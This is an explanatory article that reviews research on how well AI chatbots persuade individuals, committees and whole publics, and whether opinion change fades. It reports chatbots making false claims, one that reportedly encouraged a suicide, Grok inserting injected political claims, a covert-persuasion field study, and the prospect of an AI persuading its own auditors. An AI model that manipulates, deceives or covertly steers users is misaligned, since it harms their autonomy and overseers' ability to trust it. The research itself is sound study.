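# AI persuasion of individuals and of whole populations, and whether opinion change can be reversed

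## Scale and reversibility: the basic ideas

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, favour or do. In most of the research, the AI is a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary written language. AI systems can also write posts, adverts and messages for people or automated accounts to distribute. How much harm this does depends on how convincing the AI is, how many people the persuasion reaches, whether their opinions later return to where they were, and what the opinions are about.

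The potential audience for AI persuasion is now very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use the company's products, which include ChatGPT, every week. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, though only 8% were using them for information about that year's elections. In experiments, AI systems now out-persuade even expert humans. Whoever controls a popular chatbot can also change what it tells all its users at once. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, use the episode to illustrate the common fear that AI companies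 could steer the beliefs of millions of users. A more distant worry is that an ideology spread in this way could become too entrenched to dislodge.

### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. This separates it from coercion, which works through threats or incentives nobody could refuse. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in ways that damage a person's capacity to decide. Deception is a type of manipulation that works by instilling false beliefs.

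Not everyone uses these words this way. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and it is easy to find cases that fit one account but not another. For instance, if manipulation must be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not count, because the target will almost certainly notice them.

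The wide sense of "persuasion" is the practical one to use in experiments. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that a person or an AI system instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix rational and manipulative methods, and that there may be no sharp line between them. For example, a case that selects only the favourable facts can consist entirely of true statements. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. If the client signs up, we can't tell from that decision alone which method worked. Similarly, we can't tell from the size of an average shift in opinion how much of it sound argument produced. A respectable method can also have a bad result, as when someone gives a child a nutritious meal for excellent reasons without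 knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

### Beliefs, attitudes and actions

A belief is agreement that a claim is factually correct. An attitude is an evaluation, ranging from negative to positive. *Mental health nurses' measured attitudes to people and practice*, a review of British research, uses the American Psychological Association's definition, which describes an attitude as "relatively enduring and general". For example, someone might believe that universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, would lead people to work less. Opposing the policy is an attitude, and voting against it is an action. That person may give up the belief but still oppose the policy, perhaps because of its cost. "Opinion" is a convenient word for both beliefs and attitudes.

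A shift in attitudes is a poor guide to how many people will act, so actions need to be measured separately. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that obtained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. With so few conditions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate link. A weak link is plausible, though, because attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported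 the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual design. Each participant first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned participants to different conversations. Some had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with an AI instructed to persuade them. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. Everyone then rated the same statement again.

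The comparison group is needed because answers can change for reasons other than persuasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average rating rises from 40 to 55 among people who talked with the persuasive AI, and from 40 to 42 in the comparison group. Something else caused that 2-point rise, perhaps the day's news or answering the same question twice. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the same influence should have acted on both. The persuasive effect is therefore 55 minus 42, or 13 points, rather than the full 15. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines the effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions after the conversation.

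Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely opinions vary within a group. If opinions follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

The effect of AI persuasion in an experiment by Velez and colleagues can be expressed in several units. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in their daily lives. At the end of the study, some participants had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view of universal basic income. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. This was 0.49 points on the study's five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the exact middle of the group to ahead of about 64% of it.

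Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. Counted this way, the same conversation moved 21% of the "electorate" to the side the AI had argued for. This is larger than 12 because a vote has a threshold, and someone just short of it needs only a small push to count as a convert. Papers in this field use "percentage points" both for movement along a 0 to 100 scale and for changes in the share of people who say yes, so it is worth checking which one a headline figure refers to.

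With another group, the chatbot spent eight weeks slipping arguments about basic income into conversations on related subjects. This covert persuasion moved opinion by an average of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the one open conversation. But that average includes the 40% of the group who never had a conversation in which basic income came up. If the chatbot influenced only the other 60%, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

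### What an average conceals

Very different changes in opinion can produce the same average shift of 10 points. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 might be strongly opposed to a proposal and rate it 0, while the other 900 are mildly opposed and rate it 45. Persuasion could raise everyone's rating by 10 points, or it could raise the 100 strong opponents' ratings from 0 to 100 and leave everyone else's unchanged.

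| | Before | Everyone moves 10 points | A tenth move 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the 100 fierce opponents | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Rating of the 900 mild opponents | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Average rating | 40.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| People above the midpoint of 50 | 0 | 900 | 100 |

An experiment would measure the same effect in both cases. In the first, the proposal would win a referendum by nine to one, but its support would be so weak that a drift of 6 points would wipe it out. In the second, it would lose by the same margin but would have gained 100 people who might donate money or volunteer. Which case is worse depends on the opinion, because a tax proposal needs a majority, while a violent movement can do great damage with a tenth of the population.

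The statistics paper *Causal quartets* (2023) uses diagrams to show how one average effect of 0.1 could be a constant effect on everybody, a more or less variable one, or an occasional large effect on a few. Researchers cannot directly observe which of these has occurred, since nobody can be both persuaded and left alone, but the spread of answers gives clues. In the second case above, a cluster of people would appear at 100 with no counterpart in the comparison group. Reports of how many people changed sides also help. In the experiments on British policy, where the AI's average effect was about 14 points, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 48% of those who began as opponents and talked with the AI ended up as supporters, which is hard to reconcile with a handful of dramatic conversions.

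### One person, a small group, a whole public

Persuasion can do harm at three scales. At the smallest, the target is one person, and the harm can be fatal without showing up in any measure of public opinion. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him.

The next scale is a small group with power over a decision, such as a company board, a parliamentary committee or a panel of judges. *On the concept of political manipulation* distinguishes the manipulation of individuals from that of committees, institutions and states. If a committee of nine is split five to four, changing one mind in the majority reverses the outcome, so a persuader who can identify the wavering member doesn't need a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a version specific to AI, in which a system with its own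 aims persuades the people who audit it.

The effect of persuasion on a whole population also depends on reach, the share of people who receive the message at all. A first estimate of the shift in average opinion is reach multiplied by the effect on those reached. Suppose that the 8% of American adults who were using chatbots for election information had each had one conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, which shifted opinion by about 12 points. Average opinion among all adults would have moved by about 1 point. That could decide a very close election, but it would be far from transforming public opinion. Simon argues on similar grounds that making a message persuasive is easier than getting people's attention.

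The multiplication, however, assumes that each person hears the message alone, keeps it to themselves and meets no opposing argument. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest in *Can AI persuade us?* that the main risk may come much more from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content than from the power of any single message. A network of accounts can make an opinion look widespread, which may influence people whom no chatbot has tried to persuade.

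### Four tests of reversibility

"Reversible" can mean at least four things, and a change of opinion may be reversible in one sense but not another. For example, a couple on holiday might sit through a sales talk and sign a contract for a timeshare, the right to use a flat for one week a year.

A change of opinion may well fade by itself. To check, researchers question the same people again later and calculate retention, the share of the immediate effect that is still measurable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the later experiments against expert persuaders, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when participants answered again, in most cases around ten months afterwards. Fading protects people only if it happens before they act on the changed opinion, so a change that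 lasts a week can still affect a vote held the next day.

Correction may reverse a change of opinion, as when somebody shows the couple what similar timeshare weeks sell for second-hand. Unlike fading, correction requires a person or an institution to find out that a claim was wrong, reach the people who heard it, and be believed. It may also change a belief without changing the attitude that rested on it; for example, the couple may accept that they overpaid and still love the resort.

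The influence of a persuader may end when the persuader is withdrawn, or it may continue among the people persuaded. Suppose a salesman sells a couple a timeshare week. Once he has gone and nobody repeats the pitch, its influence may end. But if the couple has talked a sister into buying the following week, and the two households now praise the place to each other, removing the salesman would change nothing. For AI, withdrawal means switching off the chatbot or deleting the accounts. The result can differ from ordinary fading if people have used the system every day, so that it renewed the opinion as fast as it faded, or if they have begun to persuade one another.

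The consequences of a change of opinion can remain after the opinion has changed back. Once the cancellation period has ended, the couple owe the money whatever they now think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' work on charitable giving provides a benign example. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the comparison group. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could detect no remaining effect of the conversation, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Elections work in much the same way, since the winner normally serves out the term even if voters return to their old opinions within a month.

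## Persuading one person or a small group

Researchers have measured AI persuasion best in text conversations with one person. For the contest with expert humans described earlier, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, and the fourth concerned donations to charity. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the policy experiments, the researchers instructed them to persuade mainly by providing information.

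The researchers offered the best human performers in most groups prizes of up to £1,000. They also let the debaters choose which proposals everyone would argue about, and paid them for about eight hours of research beforehand. The AI still had the larger effect in every comparison. The figures below are points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
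|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better from major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points across the three policy experiments, slightly below the 14 points for the first two alone. The debaters included four world champions, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public over a career. No individual's estimated effect matched the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received extra coaching.

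The AI also did better at raising money. In the fourth experiment, it competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased the average gift from the £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, while the AI, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, increased it by about 21 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was about 13 pence higher. The bonus was a small windfall, though, so the result is only weak evidence about large or regular donations.

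### Length, speed and the number of claims

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. Those debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place.

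After the coaching, the debaters made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation but were not detectably more persuasive. The unrestricted AI beat them by 4.1 points. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the debaters and the slowed-down AI was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The researchers attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation. The restrictions cut it from about 37 to about 12. They also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Most of the human conversations relied more on stories, shared values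 or open questions than on facts, and these were no more persuasive than the factual ones.

It is unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that suits the listener. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The restrictions changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The platform also prevented everyone from pasting text, so a human campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better than these debaters.

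Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

The earlier experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* varied the AI itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. This let them estimate how much each feature of an AI system adds to its persuasiveness.

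| Change to the AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of the model GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, in place of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| A conversation in place of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
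| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in post-training. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

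A small organisation could afford to copy the method of choosing among drafts. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. The commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the method, perhaps because their drafts were too alike to offer much choice.

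Most of these results were related to claim density. Each extra claim went with an increase of about 0.3 points, and differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all conditions and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. Models told to use facts were more persuasive than those given any of the seven alternative instructions. Two techniques well regarded by human campaigners, recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

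The extra claims were less reliable. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the models were told to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average condition.

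False claims seem to be more a by-product of this process than a source of its persuasive power. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Another form of training, in which models imitated successful conversations, made them more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. A developer might therefore be able to make a persuasive AI more truthful without making it much less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the work, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that such an AI could still mislead by omission.

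### Voters and campaign advertising

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy proposal they have seldom considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change views of candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), with experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Short conversations moved voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The AI could also strengthen existing support, but it appeared more effective on people who began as opponents, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Arguments based on facts were again more effective, here compared with discussion of the candidates' personalities.

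The AI sometimes made false claims despite instructions to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai worry that models' knowledge is better on some subjects than others, so they spread errors unevenly. If so, two candidates could give the same AI the same instructions to be truthful and still get campaigns that differ in accuracy. Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is uncertain whether it would be as persuasive in a real campaign.

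The added risk from AI persuasion depends partly on how it compares with the methods campaigns already use. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with video adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. Their two experiments involved 19,145 people and seven leading models of 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges, an advert raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. An advert raised the share of people opposed to a $15 minimum wage by 5.9 points, and the chatbots raised it by 13.6 on average.

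The minimum-wage comparison is the weaker of the two. A technical fault made the advert appear as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues instead used the result of an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants. People also spent much more time with the chatbots. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the AI. The advert may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention, and people rarely sit through such a conversation outside a paid study.

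Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 was usually the least. In the second experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the views of 16.7% of people about the minimum wage, and Grok 4 shifted those of 10.7%. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another, even one of similar general ability.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence that complicates the theory of claim density. They told the models to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, but on average it made no difference. It reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 to 13 points and that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11, while Claude and Grok showed gains that were small relative to their margins of error. Conversations that another AI rated as having more prominent sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest. The most persuasive conversations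 urged people to do something, such as sign a petition. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind.

One set of findings rests on a rating of how prominent the evidence was and the other on a count of claims, so they do not quite contradict each other. The count has stronger support because it predicted the results of both human and AI persuaders, and an AI lost its lead when it had to make fewer claims. But telling a model to use facts evidently does not reliably make it persuasive.

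### What microtargeting adds

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message to fit the traits of a particular person or group. It became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used data from millions of Facebook users in the 2016 US presidential campaign. The persuader has to learn something about the target, predict which message will work best on that kind of person, and deliver it. AI makes it much easier to tailor the message, because a model can write a new one for every person.

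Targeting can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Take two messages and a population that is half young and half old, with these invented effects in points:

| | Effect on the young | Effect on the old | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets message A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Everyone gets message B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Each group gets the message that suits it | 8 | 6 | 7 |
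| Each group gets the wrong message | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Good targeting produces 7 points here, which is only 1 point more than sending everyone message A, 2 points more than choosing between the messages at random, and 4 points more than getting the targeting backwards. Researchers could truthfully report any of these three gains. If older people also responded best to message A, targeting would gain nothing over sending A to everyone.

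Let e(m, x) be the effect of message m on people with trait x. If each person gets the message that works best for their trait, the average effect is the average over people of max e(m, x), where the max is taken over m. Targeting can improve on the best single message by at most this average minus the largest average effect that any one message achieves. This difference cannot be negative, but a real persuader has to guess the values of e(m, x), and bad guesses can make targeted messages work worse than a good general one.

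*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) measured how much targeting adds to a message's persuasive effect. More than 5,000 people saw either plain facts, a message chosen for their traits, a message chosen at random, or the message that had done best in earlier tests, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. On immigration, the targeted messages beat both the random message and the best single message. But targeting on one trait, such as age or ideology, worked as well as targeting on several, according to MIT News. If so, a campaign would gain little from the detailed personal profiles that cause the most alarm.

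Those messages already existed, but in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a new one for each participant, using up to nine facts about their background and politics. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points on average, compared with 6.2 for GPT-4's best general message and 3.1 for messages tailored to the wrong traits. The effect of the tailored messages was not reliably different from either of the others, and giving GPT-4 more facts about a person did not detectably help. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages were clearly less persuasive than the general one, moving opinion by 7.3 points rather than 11.9.

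Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The same argument for a policy may be the most persuasive one for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately, or it may have reduced each group to a stereotype that put its members off. They do not consider the question settled, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agree with their critics that better models or other methods might succeed.

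Studies of personality have given more positive results. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, measured people's openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a liking for new things, and asked them to rate political adverts. People found an advert slightly more persuasive when it matched their personality. The effect was smaller for adverts rewritten by ChatGPT than for real ones. For adverts rewritten by the older GPT-3, it fell just short of statistical significance. Matz and colleagues, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), likewise found that messages written by ChatGPT to match people's traits could influence attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to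 eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that adverts tailored to personality kept a persuasive advantage even when they carried pop-up warnings.

However, ratings of how persuasive an advert seems don't measure whether it changed anyone's opinion. Simchon and colleagues defend their ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, but that leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised decision aids, cites an experiment in which people rated the AI models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, even though those models changed opinions least.

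The most widely quoted evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive has become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants who debated an informed GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated an uninformed human. The original article also reported that the informed GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than the uninformed one, but this result came from a calculation error, which the researchers corrected in an *Author Correction* (2026). The informed GPT-4 still has an estimated 49% advantage in the odds, but the plausible range runs from a 3% disadvantage to a 128%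 advantage, so the experiment was too small to show whether personal information helped.

Larger experiments suggest that personalisation has a small benefit at most. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* tested three methods, one of which gave the AI the participant's own explanation of their views. The methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added as much as 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a general one.

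Reviews therefore call the evidence mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites gains of about 3 percentage points in some studies and small or no effects in others, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting. Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in what the studies compared. Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched adverts with badly matched ones, which is the easiest test for tailoring to pass. Salvi and colleagues' clearest result compared an informed AI with an uninformed human, so it doesn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the AI. Tailoring has usually gained little over the best general message, which is a harder test.

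Conversation also blurs the comparison between personalised and non-personalised AI, because even a chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about someone will soon read their objections and can answer them. Since its replies are then partly personalised, giving it personal data may add little. That would explain why personal data made so little difference in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, but it cannot explain Hackenburg and Margetts's result, because their messages were not conversations.

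### Models that remember their users

Most of these experiments involved a single session, but an everyday assistant may talk with the same person for months and remember what they said. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues studied 992 people who asked an AI for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had a memory of the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, and a third had neither. The study shows how people's receptiveness changes as they get used to a model, although it tested relationship advice rather than political persuasion.

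Over the five days, participants felt increasingly close to the AI and rated it as more competent and useful. These increases were about the same whether or not the AI knew anything about the person. Participants also became more willing to take its advice. At first, those with a personalised AI were less willing than the others, perhaps because its familiarity felt intrusive. But the version with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its early gap must have come from its different instructions or from chance.

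Memory itself may have had some effects. The rate at which people disclosed personal details grew faster with the AI that remembered them. In a task after the last session, they also accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses and need repeating. Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the change over the week to repeated contact. But everyone in the study talked to an AI, so some of that change could have come from getting used to the task or to answering the same questions every day.

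### Committees, boards and officials

None of the experiments above tested persuasion on serving ministers, company directors or judges, and none measured a group's joint decision. In the conversation experiments, each participant talked with one persuader in private. The claims below about small groups are therefore inferred from how individual members of the public behaved.

A moderate advantage in persuading each person becomes a large one when several people must be won over. In the British policy experiments, the AI converted 48% of opponents, while the different groups of human persuaders converted between 24% and 34%. Suppose a committee of nine opposes a plan by seven votes to two, and a persuader talks privately with all seven opponents, three of whom must change sides. If committee members changed their minds at the same rates as in the experiments, independently of one another,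 the AI would win the vote about 74% of the time and human persuaders between 22% and 44% of the time. The gap would be narrower if the original vote were five to four and only one opponent had to change sides. The AI would then win about 96% of the time and human persuaders between 75% and 87% of the time.

Actual committee members would probably be harder to move, since many have studied the question and have their own reasons for their votes. But a persuader with seven targets can devote far more resources to each than one with seven million. An AI agent could read everything a member has published, prepare answers to the likely objections, and choose each reply from many drafts. Personal information may also be more useful for deciding whom to approach than how to phrase the message. *Annie, Are You Okay?* points out that asking people for their initial position reveals whose opinions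 have the most room to change.

An AI could also try to persuade the same person repeatedly. Officials who use an AI assistant every day might grow to trust it, as Akbulut's participants did over five days. A conversation just before a vote would matter even if its effect soon faded. Researchers still need to test whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, and the eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income had only a small effect in total.

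Expertise offers some protection, though the experiments give little idea how much. The AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. The second group was the better-informed part of an online sample, and a finance minister discussing tax would know far more. Experts should also be better at spotting false claims, and a persuasive AI may make many of them. An AI can lose influence even with ordinary people if its arguments are poor. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

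Decision-makers also hear from other persuaders. The human persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they talked with, whereas a minister has longtime advisers and a director has colleagues. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than them. But heavy use of AI could weaken this safeguard. Akbulut and colleagues report that, after five days, people in two of their three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. The exception was the group whose AI had the questionnaire summary.

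When opposing lobbyists both have access to the best AI, neither gains an advantage from it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that power could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions their AI will argue for. A company could favor one side by having its model refuse to help the other.

Finally, committee members deliberate together, so one who checks a doubtful figure can warn the others. A person alone with a chatbot can't count on such a warning. But a member the AI has persuaded can also repeat its arguments to colleagues who have never used it, and they may trust those arguments more from someone they know. Members may also be harder to persuade once they have spoken in public. In Salvi's debates, participants had to defend a side the researchers assigned, and all but one of the groups moved closer to their assigned side. The exception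 was the group that debated a GPT-4 with personal information about them.

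## Why effects shrink when persuasion is spread over a whole public

AI models that move opinion by 13 points in conversations people are paid to have would move public opinion much less, because nobody can talk with every voter who matters and most voters never asked to discuss the subject. Someone who needs three votes on a committee, by contrast, can talk with every member who matters. The size of the drop depends largely on what happens before and after the conversation.

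### From one conversation to public opinion

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps. People must first receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in. They must then accept it, and they may not if it clashes with what they already believe. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this account to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They point out that most experiments measure only acceptance, because every participant has to receive the message.

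Opposing messages may also move people back afterwards. The whole chain can be written as a product:

shift in average opinion = R × A × E × K

R is the share of the public that a message reaches, and A is the share of those people who pay attention to it. E is its average effect on the people who pay attention, and K is the share of that effect left after rivals counter the message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message reaches 30% of the public, half of them pay attention, their opinion moves by 10 points on average, and rivals undo 40% of the change. Average opinion across the public then shifts by R × A × E × K, which is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 0.9 points. Doubling either the message's persuasiveness or its audience would raise this to 1.8 points.

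K is probably the hardest of the four to estimate. When two equally skilled campaigns target the same voters, K may be close to zero for both. It should be higher for a company that secretly adds arguments to its own chatbot's answers, because opponents who don't know about the campaign can't reply to it.

Multiplying reach by the average effect also assumes that the people a message reaches are as easy to move as everyone else. Zaller's account suggests they are harder to move, since people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are better equipped to resist them. Suppose a fifth of the public follow politics closely, and a message reaches half of them and moves that half by 2 points. It reaches only 5% of everyone else, but moves that 5% by 12 points. Reach is then 14% overall, and an experiment that exposed everyone to the message would find an average effect of 10 points.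 Multiplying the two gives a shift of 1.4 points across the public, but the true shift is only 0.68.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best test of this chain so far, because the participants chose what to talk about. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice conversations, and let participants import a summary of their preferences from their usual AI. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the service, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

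| Group | People | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against their view of universal basic income when the chance arose | Neutral subject |
| Comparison | 1,106 | Ordinary | Neutral subject |
| Overt persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against their view of universal basic income |

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose this subject to give the chatbot a good chance of changing opinions, because few Americans have settled views on basic income and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. They also paid participants $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

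The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken 11 more weeks.

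The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and those conversations were unevenly distributed among participants. Each participant had about 65 conversations, so roughly 90% of participants would have seen at least one mention if the mentions had been spread at random. Arguments for basic income were easier to work into conversations than arguments against it. The arguments for it reached 65% of the people they were aimed at, compared with 56% for the arguments against.

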